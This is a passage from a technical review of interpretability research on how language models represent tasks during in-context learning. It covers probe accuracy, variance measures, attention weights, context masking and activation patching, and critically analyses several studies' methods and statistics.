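A low value means the tasks form compact clusters far apart. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the three training points of each task have a variance of 4/3, and the squared distance between the centroids is 20. The fraction is therefore $1/15$, and counting the pair in both orders gives a TDNV of 0.13. The formula sums over all ordered pairs, so TDNV tends to grow with the number of tasks. Two tasks with nearly identical averages can also dominate the sum, because the squared distance between those averages is in the denominator.

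Jiang and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, each with fifteen demonstrations. In one set of five tasks, the correct output for a given letter was the same letter, the next letter, the previous letter, the letter two places on, or the capital. In DeepSeek-Coder-7B, TDNV fell through the early layers and rose through the later ones. The same U-shaped curve appeared in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Mamba, a state-space model without attention. It also appeared for five tasks on lists.

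Two comparisons suggest that the curve reflects something learned about the tasks. In Amber-6.7B, TDNV was flat across layers when the weights were random, and the U shape emerged during training. Jiang and colleagues also corrupted demonstrations. When every pair was wrong, the U shape disappeared, so the words and symbols in the prompt were not enough to produce it. With up to 40% wrong pairs, the lowest TDNV stayed below 1 and the model's answers were only slightly worse.

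TDNV also depends on the amount of evidence. Adding new demonstrations lowered it at every layer, but repeating old ones had little effect on its minimum. When Jiang and colleagues corrupted one demonstration and measured TDNV at the arrow in each demonstration, it increased most at the arrow of the next one. This is expected from the causal mask, because the arrow in the corrupted demonstration comes before the wrong output and cannot attend to it. The effect faded as more correct demonstrations followed.

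Jiang and colleagues explain the U shape as compression of task information in early layers, followed by expansion as later layers bring in the query and produce the answer. To support this, they applied the model's output classifier directly to activations from intermediate layers, and its accuracy began to rise at about the layer where TDNV stopped falling. The explanation is reasonable, but TDNV can rise either because activations within each task spread out or because the task averages move closer together. Plotting these two parts of the ratio separately would show which happened.

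A rising TDNV does not have to lower probe accuracy. Suppose that the activations for two tasks vary equally in all $d$ directions, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that their averages are a distance $D$ apart. If the variation is normally distributed and the probe knows both averages exactly, then

$$\text{fraction in TDNV} = \frac{d\sigma^2}{D^2}, \qquad \text{probe error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right),$$

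where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $D = 10\sigma$, the fraction is about 31, but the probe makes only one error in about 3.5 million classifications. Variation in every direction raises TDNV, whereas a nearest-centroid probe is affected only by variation along the line between the averages. A low TDNV does guarantee good separation. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probe confuses task $t$ with task $t'$ on at most a share $4\,\mathrm{var}_t/D^2$ of its activations, which is 4% if the variance is 1% of the squared distance.

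### Task identity and the class of the input

Some well-known depth curves come from probes that predict the class of the input instead of the task. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) used six sentence-classification datasets, including ones on sentiment. A centroid probe used the activation at a pre-answer token to predict the correct label for the sentence just before it, such as "positive" or "negative" in a sentiment dataset. Every prompt in a dataset has the same task, so a probe for task identity would have nothing to predict.

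| Task in the demonstrations | Query | Task identity | Class of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | happy | sentiment | positive |
| Sentiment | terrible | sentiment | negative |
| Antonym | happy | antonym | positive, though the task does not ask for it |

Changing the query from "happy" to "terrible" changes the class but not the task, and changing the demonstrations from sentiment to antonyms does the reverse. The two sentiment prompts must therefore get the same label from a good task probe but different labels from a good class probe.

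In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, Cho and colleagues' probe scored 84.27% at layer 34 and 83.24% at the final layer. Guessing would average 32.5% across the six datasets, which have two to six classes. The model's own answers were correct 66.19% of the time, and applying its output classifier at layer 34 gave 49.29%. The probe could therefore decode the class about as accurately before the midpoint as at the end, well before the model could output it as an answer. Cho and colleagues did not run this probe on the label tokens because those tokens give away the class.

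*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar curve for logistic regression at the final prompt token. With eight demonstrations in Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose quickly in early layers and then levelled off. It was only slightly higher than in prompts without demonstrations. The demonstrations mainly improved how well the activations in later layers aligned with the directions the model uses to output the labels. Two researchers worked on both papers, so their agreement is not fully independent.

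The comparison without demonstrations matters most because a model can represent a sentence as positive from pretraining alone, even if nothing in the prompt sets the task. An early plateau in class accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model has inferred the task by that layer.

### Explaining the disagreements

The studies' main results are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Variable | Position | Measure | Result over depth |
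|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Zhang | Task identity | Last demonstration token, newline | Nearest centroid | 100% from layer 4 of 0–27 |
| Cheng and Zhang | Task identity | First query token | Nearest centroid | Highest at layer 12, 83.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Task identity | Five format tokens | Linear probe | Almost perfect at a middle layer |
| Han and colleagues | Task identity | Final prompt token | Nearest neighbours | Peaks at layers 13 and 15 of 32 |
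| Jiang and colleagues | Task identity | Final prompt token | TDNV | Best separation at an intermediate layer |
| Cho and colleagues | Class of the input | Pre-answer token | Nearest centroid | 84% at layer 34 of 80, 83% at full depth |
| Yang and colleagues | Class of the input | Final prompt token | Logistic regression | Early rise, then a plateau |

The largest contrast is between Cheng and Zhang's 100% at layer 4 and Han and colleagues' average of 0.43 at layer 13. The choice of tasks probably explains much of it, because Cheng and Zhang's outputs reveal far more about the task than strings of binary digits do. Position also matters, since only the last demonstration token contains part of an output from the start. In Han and colleagues' small transformer, the position was a demonstration output, as in Cheng and Zhang's study, but the outputs did not reveal the task. The tasks separated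 at layer 5 of 12, which is later relative to the model's depth than Cheng and Zhang's layer 4. This comparison is only suggestive, because the small model was trained solely on regression.

Token position and the choice of measure can together explain why task separation declines in late layers in some studies but not in others. At the final prompt token, late layers produce an answer, which usually differs between prompts for the same task. This adds variance within each task, which raises TDNV and can give an activation more neighbours from other tasks. At the last demonstration token or the newline after it, the next token is usually a fixed part of the format, so predicting it should not spread the activations of one task apart. The small transformer's results also fit this explanation, because its tasks stayed separate at output tokens, where it did not have to predict an answer.

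These explanations don't account for the difference at the start of the query. Li and colleagues' "Q" comes after the demonstrations and before the query's own words, and their probes identified the task there almost perfectly. If Cheng and Zhang's first query token is the word "Input", it plays the same role, but their probe never scored above 83.3%, even on tasks that leak more. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this, since the interval given earlier for 20 correct out of 24 extends only to 93%. The models differ in size and training, and nearest centroids on raw activations may miss a direction that a trained linear probe finds. If the token is instead the query's first word, differences between words would add variance unrelated to the task. Running logistic regression at both tokens in Cheng and Zhang's model would distinguish these possibilities.

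It is also unclear whether task identity becomes harder for a linear probe to decode in the last layers at the final prompt token. Han and colleagues' score falls and Jiang and colleagues' TDNV rises, but a linear probe could stay at its maximum accuracy in both cases. Training a logistic regression probe at every layer on Han and colleagues' tasks, and scoring each task separately, would settle the question for those tasks.

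The published maps do not show the depth at which probe accuracy on demonstration tokens saturates in a pretrained language model when the outputs do not leak the task. Li and colleagues' nine list operations come closest to such a test, but a probe could reach 56% accuracy on them from input and output lengths alone, as calculated earlier.

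## What early saturation at the demonstrations implies about information flow

Cheng and Zhang treat their accuracy map as evidence of movement. Accuracy reaches its ceiling at the demonstrations by layer 4 and rises more slowly at the first query token, which they say suggests that information flows from the demonstrations to the query. The inference has four steps:

1. Probe accuracy at the demonstration tokens reaches its ceiling in early layers.
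2. The model has therefore finished inferring the task at those tokens.
3. Probe accuracy at the query rises in later layers.
4. Attention heads at the query are therefore copying the finished task information from the demonstrations during those layers.

The causal mask fixes the direction of flow, since it lets information move only from the demonstrations to the query. When outputs leak the task, the order of the two curves also adds little, because the output token itself lets a probe at the demonstrations decode the task in earlier layers.

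The curves might add evidence about when information moved, what it was and which route it took. Steps 2 and 4 make claims about all three, but probe accuracy alone supports neither step.

### Dating a transfer

If a demonstration's output token reveals the task by itself, a high probe score there doesn't show by which layer task information arrived from earlier tokens, because the probe may only be detecting the token's identity. In the list tasks, the output word alone doesn't reveal the task, so an above-chance score at that token shows that the information had arrived by the probed layer.

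A separator that is identical across tasks shows more clearly when task information arrives. An above-chance score there after layer $\ell$ means that attention brought in something task-dependent at layer $\ell$ or earlier. Cheng and Zhang's probe already scored 62.5% at the separator after the first layer, so attention in that layer had brought in some task-dependent information, though perhaps only about the form of the output.

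The layer where probe accuracy saturates is only an upper bound on where the task information arrives. The information may have arrived several layers earlier in a form that the linear probe couldn't separate. Probe accuracy also doesn't show where the information came from, since a newline token can attend to the output before it, to the input, or to an earlier newline that already contains information from both.

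The same reasoning applies to the first query token if it is the constant word "Input". The probe was right on 6 of 24 prompts at this token after layer 2. Random guessing would get six or more right about 7% of the time, so the evidence at layer 2 is weak. Task information had clearly moved to the token by layer 4, the same measured layer at which probe accuracy at the demonstration tokens saturated.

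This fits poorly with Cheng and Zhang's own timeline, in which layers 0 to 8 encode output templates and layers 8 to 14 aggregate them at the query. The query probe was already right on 18 prompts at layer 8, and on only two more by layer 12. If the token is instead the query's first word, the curve doesn't show when aggregation happens, because the probe could be relying on what kind of word it is.

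### What a ceiling hides

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the separation between tasks can keep growing. For the two normally distributed tasks considered earlier, accuracy is $\Phi(D/2\sigma)$, where $D$ is the distance between their averages and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The table shows an invented case where separation grows steadily at both positions.

| Layer | $D/\sigma$, demonstration token | Accuracy | $D/\sigma$, query token | Accuracy |
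|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 84.1% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 99.4% | 1 | 69.1% |
| 8 | 8 | 100.0% | 2 | 84.1% |
| 12 | 11 | 100.0% | 3 | 93.3% |

At the demonstration token, separation more than doubles between layers 4 and 12, while accuracy rises by less than a point. With 24 held-out prompts, all three layers would usually score 100%. In this example both positions change at a constant rate throughout, although the accuracy curves suggest that the model processes the demonstrations first and the query afterward. Step 2 of the inference therefore fails, because probe accuracy may reach its ceiling well before the model stops adding information.

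One remedy is to report the probe's margin on held-out prompts, which is its score for the correct task minus its highest score for any other task. Margins are comparable between layers only if the researcher standardises the activations and uses the same regularisation at every layer. Unregularised logistic regression can increase its weights, and therefore the margins, without limit once it separates the training data.

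Task-distance normalised variance is another graded measure. Jiang and colleagues found that it was lowest at the layer whose activation worked best as a task vector. A probe accuracy curve that stays at 100% for twenty layers can't single out a layer in this way.

Using fewer demonstrations can also bring accuracy below the ceiling. In one of Cheng and Zhang's experiments, the model answered correctly 64.2% of the time with one demonstration, 85.4% with two and 97.9% with five. If a probe still scored 100% with one demonstration, the prompts might be leaking the task, or the model might be identifying tasks it can't yet perform.

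A harder task set, such as the list tasks with a Null class, has a similar effect, because the accuracy of a probe on the last output token can still rise as the model combines evidence from several demonstrations.

### Several routes to the same query curve

Suppose a probe on the list tasks saturates at the last output token, "stone", by layer 4, and accuracy at the final arrow climbs from layer 5 to layer 12. At least three mechanisms would produce these curves:

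- The model works out "first item" at "stone", and heads at the final arrow copy this summary.
- Each output token holds only the position of its own word in its own list. Heads at the final arrow collect these separate pieces of evidence, and the model infers the task there.
- The newline after "stone" gathers the evidence, and the final arrow reads the newline without attending to the output tokens.

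Step 4 describes only the summary route. Cheng and Zhang's tasks allow an even simpler version of the second route, in which the query collects the raw output words. Five words in capitals are enough to identify the uppercase task, whatever the model computed at the demonstrations.

Small networks show that training can produce different routes in the same architecture. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from one of $K$ chains, so the identity of the chain was the task. When $K$ was small, the first layer turned each pair of neighbouring states into an embedding $\lambda$, and the second averaged these embeddings:

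$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i).$$

The average $\varphi_n$ behaved as a task vector. Inserting the average from another chain made the network predict according to that chain. The network could identify the chain by pooling evidence at the position where it made its prediction, so no earlier position had to supply a finished summary.

When $K$ exceeded about 94, the networks instead learned an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them. This method works on chains the networks never saw in training and needs no label for the chain. With an intermediate number of chains, the networks later switched to memorising them.

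Language models can also answer by looking up individual demonstrations. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied sentence classification with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" in three models of three to four billion parameters. In their account, middle-layer attention heads write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it. Heads at the final arrow then match the query's class against these stored classes and copy the matching labels, so no label token has to hold the whole rule, such as "foo means pleasant and bar means unpleasant".

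Their results also show at which layers later tokens read this information. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao replaced what later tokens read from the label tokens with what they would have read in a prompt where one demonstration's sentence belonged to the other class. Changing the sentence itself lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.23. Making the replacement only in layers 7–13 or only in layers 14–20 lowered it by 0.15 each, compared with 0.02 for layers 0–6 and 0.04 for layers 21–27.

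Cheng and Zhang probed the instruction-tuned version of this model and found that accuracy at the demonstrations stays at 100% from layer 4 onwards. The two studies differ in task and variable, so their results don't conflict. But the layers that mattered in Gao and Gao's results all fall within this flat range, where probe accuracy doesn't show any activity.

### Attention weights as evidence

Cheng and Zhang support their account with attention weights at layer 8. Averaged over heads, the first query token's attention weights were 0.38 on demonstration outputs, 0.12 on inputs, 0.08 on separators and 0.42 on itself. They take the higher weight on outputs than on inputs as a sign that the outputs carry the task information.

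An attention weight measures how much a head attends to a position, but not what information the head copies from it, because the head's matrix $W$ may remove everything about the task. Averaging over heads loses further detail. In a model with 24 heads, an average of 0.38 could mean that every head gives the outputs 0.38 of its attention, or that nine heads give them all of it and the rest give them none.

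The categories are also unclear. The four averages add to 1.00, which leaves nothing for the token that marks the start of the text, unless Cheng and Zhang counted it in another category or rescaled the weights. This token can matter a good deal, because Gao and Gao found that heads attend to the start of the prompt when they have nothing to retrieve.

"Outputs" may also include fixed text. Cheng and Zhang count about nineteen output positions across five demonstrations in their interventions, but the average output lengths they report never exceed two tokens. They probably included the word "Output" and its colon. If they did the same for the attention weights, part of the 0.38 is attention to tokens that are the same in every task.

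Attention weights are more informative when they vary with the model's answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, measured how much the final prompt token attended to each label word in text classification. In the deep layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, these weights predicted which label the model would choose, with an AUC close to 0.8. This is still a correlation, but it links attention to the model's answers on individual prompts, which an average over prompts cannot do.

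*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* tested whether the attention weights matter in Gemma-2 2B by replacing the vectors that determine attention from the final separator to the demonstration outputs. The replacements came from other prompts for the same task, and the information passing along those connections was left unchanged. Accuracy hardly changed on any of five tasks, so it made little difference which demonstrations received the most attention. It matters a great deal in Gao and Gao's classification tasks, because the match between classes determines which label the model copies. A researcher can't tell from the attention weights alone whether a task depends on which demonstrations receive the most attention.

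### Where the path to the answer ends

A last-layer activation $h_L^{(p)}$ at a demonstration token cannot affect the answer, however well a probe can decode the task from it. This remains true when the answer has several tokens, because the last layer's heads read activations from layer $L-1$. The model uses $h_L^{(p)}$ only to predict token $p+1$, which the prompt already contains.

The state $h_{L-1}^{(p)}$ can affect the prediction at the final prompt token only if last-layer heads at that token read it directly. States at lower layers have more paths, including indirect ones through separators or other demonstrations. A probe's accuracy curve doesn't reflect this loss of influence with depth. Cheng and Zhang's probe still scored 100% at layer 24, the deepest layer they report, although only three later layers could read from it.

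Task information can be useful at demonstration tokens even if the query doesn't need it there, because training rewards a language model for predicting every next token. Each demonstration therefore also serves as a query, with the earlier demonstrations as its examples. At the second arrow of the list prompt, the model has to predict "stone", and representing the task as "first item" helps with that prediction.

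The networks of Gibson and colleagues, for example, learned to predict the next state at every position, so each position forms its own average $\varphi_n$ in the second layer. A probe at an early position could identify the chain from this average once the network had processed enough states. But the second layer is also the last, so no later position can use the average.

### Cutting off the context from a given layer

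In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), Sia, Mueller and Duh blocked attention to the demonstrations to find out when a language model stops depending on them in translation and code generation. They set all attention weights to the context to zero from layer $j$ onwards, measured output quality, and repeated this for every $j$. Their prompts had five examples marked only with "Q:" and "A:", so the markers did not name the task.

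| Model | Layers | Task | Layer from which the context is no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | English–French translation, both directions | about 13–16 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | English–French translation, both directions | about 15–20 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | English–French translation, both directions | about 25 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 30 | code generation | about 20–23 |

Blocking the context from an early layer onward left translation quality near zero. Over a few middle layers, each extra layer of access to the context improved quality sharply, but access beyond those layers made little difference. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the number of examples had little effect on where this plateau began.

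This is causal evidence, and it extends the last-layer argument to much of the network. If Llama 3.1 8B translates almost as well without access to the context from layer 14 onwards, it doesn't need the activations that those layers would have read from the examples. Sia and colleagues estimate that skipping this step would save about 45% of the computation with five examples. A probe might still identify translation perfectly from the examples' activations at layer 20, even though the model could do the task without them.

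The plateau shows the layer by which the necessary transfer is complete. It doesn't show what information the heads transferred, although Sia and colleagues call it the point of "task recognition". By layer 14, the query tokens may hold a complete instruction to translate into French, or they may hold evidence from the examples that later layers still have to process.

Translation also makes the test easier in one respect. Once the model has produced its first French word, it can use that word as a cue to continue in French, even without access to the examples. Tasks with one-token answers would avoid this.

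Cheng and Zhang's demonstration curve saturates at layer 4 of a 28-layer Llama, while these plateaus indicate that Llama 3.1 8B needed the context for about ten layers beyond that. This is longer than one might expect if the model had finished inferring the task by layer 4. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only a hint that saturation comes well before the transfer ends. Running the masking experiment on Cheng and Zhang's tasks and model would test this directly.

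### Cutting particular connections

Blocking the whole context cuts all the routes at once, so it can't distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues blocked only the attention from label words in the demonstrations to the text before them. This changed the model's predictions considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. Isolating random non-label words also had little effect.

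"Label Words Are Anchors" concludes that label words gather information in shallow layers. The early-layer result supports this, and the comparison with random words makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. The late-layer result is weaker evidence than it looks because the architecture partly guarantees it. A change to a label word in the last layer can't reach the answer, and a change in the layer before has only one layer left to reach it.

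Wang and colleagues also tried to replace the demonstrations with a few stored activations. Activations from the label words alone were not enough, as the model tended to produce common words such as "the". When activations from the formatting tokens were added, GPT-J scored 55.6%, compared with 56.8% for the full prompt. Using random words instead of the label words lowered the score to 31.5%, but the best of twenty random selections, chosen by how well it reproduced the model's original predictions, reached 52.3%. Label words are a good place to read the demonstrations, but other tokens can work nearly as well.

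*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* tests the routes most directly. It cuts the connection from one position to another by replacing, in every layer and head, what the later position receives from the earlier one with activations from a prompt of random words. That prompt keeps the same separators, so a cut removes task information but preserves the format. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations.

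| Task | Full model | No connections through earlier separators | Separate demonstrations only | Selected connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 85% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying | 100% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Capitalization | 99% | 91% | 55% | 97% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 93% | 80% | 87% |

With "separate demonstrations only", each output token can attend to its own input, and the final separator can attend to the outputs and the query, but the demonstrations cannot attend to one another. The last column adds connections between demonstrations for tasks that need them.

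On these tasks, the relay through separators is mostly unnecessary. Cho and colleagues had proposed such a relay for text classification, in which the separator before a label passes on an encoding of the input. They found that disabling the steps of their circuit seriously damaged performance. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* points out that zeroing these connections also removes information about the prompt's format, which could explain the damage. It also notes that the two studies used different separators, with Cho and colleagues using the word "label" and the Gemma prompts using a tab.

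The outputs also pass on information beyond their own words. When the final separator read outputs from mismatched pairs such as "France" and "London", the model failed on four of the five tasks. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where seeing people paired with sports was enough. Replacing the demonstrations with different correct ones did no harm, so the model needed the relation between input and output but not the particular words. For those four tasks, this rules out the simplest version of the second route, in which the query reads only raw output words.

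The country and capitalization results are evidence against the model processing each demonstration entirely separately. Both tasks needed connections from earlier demonstrations to later ones, mostly in the lower half of the network. Information then moved from the outputs to the final separator, mostly in the middle and upper layers. So the model partly combines evidence before the query but still uses several demonstrations at the end.

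Information takes a different route when the demonstrations are ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" have the same form in the present and past, so they fit both the past-tense task and copying. With seven ambiguous demonstrations out of ten, the full model scored 95%, while the version with separate demonstrations scored 56% and mostly made copying errors. Cutting the connections through earlier separators now reduced accuracy to 85%, so separators do sometimes matter.

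Another experiment on these prompts shows that a probe could classify the task perfectly and still miss information that affects the model's answer. The experiment replaced only the activations that the final separator received from the three unambiguous demonstrations, using activations from a prompt where all ten were unambiguous. The model's accuracy fell from 90% to 46%. A probe would probably assign both sets of activations to the past-tense task with 100% accuracy, since both come from clear past-tense pairs. But the two sets differ in something the answer depends on, apparently whether the prompt also contains misleading demonstrations.

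Researchers could combine this kind of cut with a probe on the list tasks. With a Null class and two demonstrations, evidence from one demonstration alone allows at most 75% accuracy. Researchers would block all attention between the two demonstrations and train a new probe at the final arrow on the resulting activations. Accuracy above 75% would show that the model can combine the evidence at the query, since neither demonstration could have passed its evidence to the other. If accuracy exceeds 75% only without the block, the model combines the evidence at the demonstrations and then passes the result to the query.

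## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe doesn't change the model's computation, so its score can't show whether the model would answer differently without the information the probe decodes. Researchers test this by changing an activation partway through a run. In the list tasks, for example, they could replace an activation in a last-item prompt with the one from the same layer and position in a first-item prompt. Suppose the last-item prompt ends with the query "glass horse piano". If the model now answers "glass", the activation has transferred the first-item task. If it still answers "piano", the change had no effect on the answer. "Horse" would mean that the change disrupted the model without making it perform the first-item task.

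### Patching, ablation and noise

Replacing an activation with one from another run is called patching. Ablation replaces it with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average over prompts for every task. A third method adds random noise. The three changes are

$$h_\ell^{(p)} \leftarrow h_\ell^{(p),\,\text{source}}, \qquad h_\ell^{(p)} \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ or } \ \bar h_\ell^{(p)}, \qquad h_\ell^{(p)} \leftarrow h_\ell^{(p)} + \epsilon,\quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \alpha^2\sigma^2 I),$$

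where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of activations at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise.

Patching tests whether the source activation is sufficient to make the model perform the source task, given the rest of the receiving prompt. Ablation and noise test whether the original activation is necessary, meaning that the model fails without it.

A model can use an activation even if ablating or patching it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a prompt has five demonstrations, the activation at each output token holds the complete label "first item", and the model performs whichever task has the most labels. Ablating one of these activations leaves four "first item" labels. Replacing one with an activation from a last-item prompt leaves four "first item" labels and one "last item" label. The model still answers with the first item in both cases.

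| Method | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | If the model now performs the source task, the activation was sufficient in that prompt | The model doesn't use the activation, or other positions outweigh it |
| Ablation or noise | The model needed something there, or the replacement disrupted later layers | The model doesn't use the activation, or has the same information elsewhere |

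Replacing an activation with zeros can be especially disruptive, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything later layers normally receive. An average over many prompts is closer to a normal activation and keeps what the prompts have in common, such as their format.

### Patching one position and patching all of them

Cheng and Zhang averaged each activation over ten source prompts and wrote the average into ten prompts for a different task. Eight tasks give 56 ordered pairs of source and receiving task. Patching the last demonstration token or the first query token gave 0% transfer at every layer from 0 to 27. Of these results, only the one at layer 27 follows from the architecture, since a last-layer activation at those positions can't affect the answer. Patching the separator, which they tried only at layer 14, also gave 0% transfer.

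The last demonstration token was not necessary either, although a probe identified the task perfectly there from layer 4 onwards. Replacing the token's activation at layer 14 with zeros or random numbers left accuracy at 100%, and adding noise with $\alpha = 3$ had no effect at any layer.

Patching many positions at once had a very different effect. With activations from uppercase prompts at layer 8, the model wrote the query in capitals even though the demonstrations in the receiving prompt repeated words:

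| Positions patched at layer 8 | Transfer, uppercase into repeat word |
|---|---|
| All demonstration tokens | 96% |
| Output side of every demonstration | 94% |
| Input side of every demonstration | 0% |
| Last demonstration only | 0% |

The 96% comes from 50 prompts and has a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. Patching in activations from random sources, or noise of the same size, produced no transfer, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause it. Shuffling the patched activations among positions lowered transfer from 95% to 55% in a test with 20 prompts.

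This success was unusual. Only seven of the 56 pairs reached 50% transfer when Cheng and Zhang patched all demonstration tokens:

| Source task | Receiving task | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | Repeat word | 90% |
| Uppercase | Length | 80% |
| Uppercase | Doubling | 100% |
| Repeat word | Length | 100% |
| Repeat word | Doubling | 50% |
| Length | Uppercase | 100% |
| Length | Repeat word | 50% |

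Six other pairs had between 10% and 30%, and the remaining 43 had 0%. The printed results average 12.3%, although Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7%. Each pair had only ten prompts, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

Some of the zeros may have been unavoidable. The receiving prompt supplies the query, and a transfer counts only if the answer is correct for the source task. When doubling is the source, the queries are words or letter patterns, which have no double. All seven pairs with that source would therefore show 0% whatever the activations held. Writing the number 5 in capitals gives 5, so the 100% from uppercase into doubling might only mean that the model copied the number. Cheng and Zhang attribute this asymmetry to uppercase having a more general template than doubling. The list tasks avoid the problem because every query has a different correct answer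 for each task.

Only the seven successful pairs can be used to judge the single-position result, because if a pair shows no transfer even when all demonstration tokens change, its failure with one token is uninformative. With ten prompts each, the seven pairs give 70 informative prompts per layer. Zero successes out of 70 still puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 5%, so the finding that single-position patching fails at these tokens is fairly secure.

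### Why layer 8 worked best

Transfer from uppercase into repeat word changed sharply with depth:

| Layer patched | Transfer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 12 | 30% |
| 14 | 18% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 24 | 5% |

The sample size is unclear, because Cheng and Zhang report ten prompts at every layer except 8, but ten prompts can't give 15% or 18%. The peak at layer 8 is still far too large to be due to chance. Probe accuracy was 100% at layers 4, 8 and 16, so no one could have used it to predict which of them would work.

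The decline after layer 8 fits the idea that later tokens have read the demonstrations by then. Cheng and Zhang attribute the low transfer at early layers to templates that are still incomplete. This is doubtful, because if the embeddings of all the demonstration tokens were replaced with those from another prompt, the model would in effect be reading that other prompt and would perform the source task with its usual accuracy. Patching after the first layer should have nearly the same effect, yet transfer there was 5%.

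Averaging is a more likely cause. Early activations mostly represent particular words, and the average of ten different words may not represent any word. The source prompts also differ in length, so an average at a fixed position can mix words with colons. By layer 8, activations from different prompts for the same task may have enough in common for their average to be useful. The peak would then show where an average activation works best, which may not be where the model first represents the task. Patching all the demonstration tokens from a single source prompt of matching length would test this, and transfer at layer 0 should then be close to 100%.

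Cheng and Zhang found similar peaks at about 30% of the depth in three smaller models, with transfer of 60% in Llama-3.2-1B, 90% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 40% in Gemma-2-2B. Each rate comes from only ten prompts, and the interval for Gemma-2-2B runs from 17% to 69%. If averaging causes the low transfer at early layers, it would do so in these models too.

### Templates or tasks

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the demonstration tokens hold output templates, such as "one word" or "word, separator, word", rather than abstract tasks. They tested this with pairs of tasks that require the same operation but a differently written answer. Patching from "cat cat" prompts into "cat, cat" prompts gave 90% transfer. Patching from "CAT" into "CAT." and from "5" into "five" both gave 0%.

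If the activations held the template for "CAT", they should have removed the full stop, but they didn't. This counts against the simplest form of the template account, which needs an added condition that the two templates be compatible. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the number of output tokens determines compatibility. But in another analysis they report that matching token counts do not explain transfer, since uppercase into repeat word transfers 90% of the time with mismatched counts, while doubling into length transfers 0% of the time with matching counts.

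Their test of token counts is also flawed. In the receiving prompts, the model had to repeat a word a given number of times, so the correct answer to "cat 3" was "cat cat cat". Patching in activations from the ordinary repeat-word task gave 100% transfer when the number was two and 0% when it was three or four. But "cat cat" is already the correct answer to "cat 2", so a patch that did nothing would produce the same results.

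Some of the successful transfers required more than a template. When activations from the length task were patched into uppercase prompts, the model gave the correct number of letters all ten times. A template for a single digit doesn't specify that the model should count letters, or which digit it should write. For sentiment, patching from prompts with the labels "positive" and "negative" into prompts with "good" and "bad" gave 100% transfer, and the reverse gave 95%. Cheng and Zhang take this as evidence for an abstract sentiment template that is separate from the labels. But a transfer counts as successful only if the answer is correct for the source task, so the patched activations must have carried the source labels too.

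Together, these results suggest that the patched activations hold information about both the operation and the form of its output. Cheng and Zhang acknowledge that the model may infer an abstract rule and express it through a template.

### Copies or pieces

The word "distributed" can describe two different arrangements. Each demonstration might hold a complete copy of the task, or each might hold a piece that is useless without the others. Cheng and Zhang describe the encoding as fault-tolerant, which suggests copies, but also as having low redundancy, which suggests pieces. They base the second description on what happened when they patched random subsets of about nineteen output positions:

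| Output positions patched | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

A sharp rise like this doesn't show that each position holds a necessary piece. In the earlier example with five complete labels, patching one or two has no effect but patching three changes the task, because the source task has to outweigh the evidence for the receiving prompt's own task that remains at the unpatched positions.

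The same competition affects an experiment that varied the number of demonstrations in the source prompt. Transfer was 0% with one, two or three source demonstrations and 93% with five. Cheng and Zhang infer that the task encoding needs a critical mass of demonstrations. But a source prompt with three demonstrations supplies activations for only three of the five demonstrations in the receiving prompt. The other two remain unpatched, so using fewer source demonstrations also increases the competing evidence.

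In a separate, more informative experiment, Cheng and Zhang kept five demonstrations in the source prompts and varied the number in the receiving prompts. Mean transfer was 33.3% whether the receiving prompts had one, two, three or five demonstrations, so patching one demonstration in the shortest prompts worked as often as patching five in the longest. However, patching only the last of five demonstrations gave 0%. This suggests that activations at one demonstration can be enough when no others compete with them, although the model was also less confident about the receiving task with one demonstration.

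Transfer was still 32.1% when the receiving prompts had eight demonstrations, three of which had no counterpart in the source prompts. A majority rule could explain this, since five demonstrations outnumber three, but it could not explain why transfer failed with three source demonstrations against two. The discrepancy may come from how positions were matched between prompts of different lengths, which Cheng and Zhang do not describe.

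Even the activations from one demonstration may contain information from others, because later demonstrations can attend to earlier ones. The source prompt should therefore contain only one demonstration. To test whether each demonstration's output token holds a full copy of the task information or only part of it, a researcher could patch that single demonstration's output token into a prompt whose other demonstrations follow no rule, like the Null class in the list set. These demonstrations would preserve the format without favouring a competing task.

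### A single activation that restores the task

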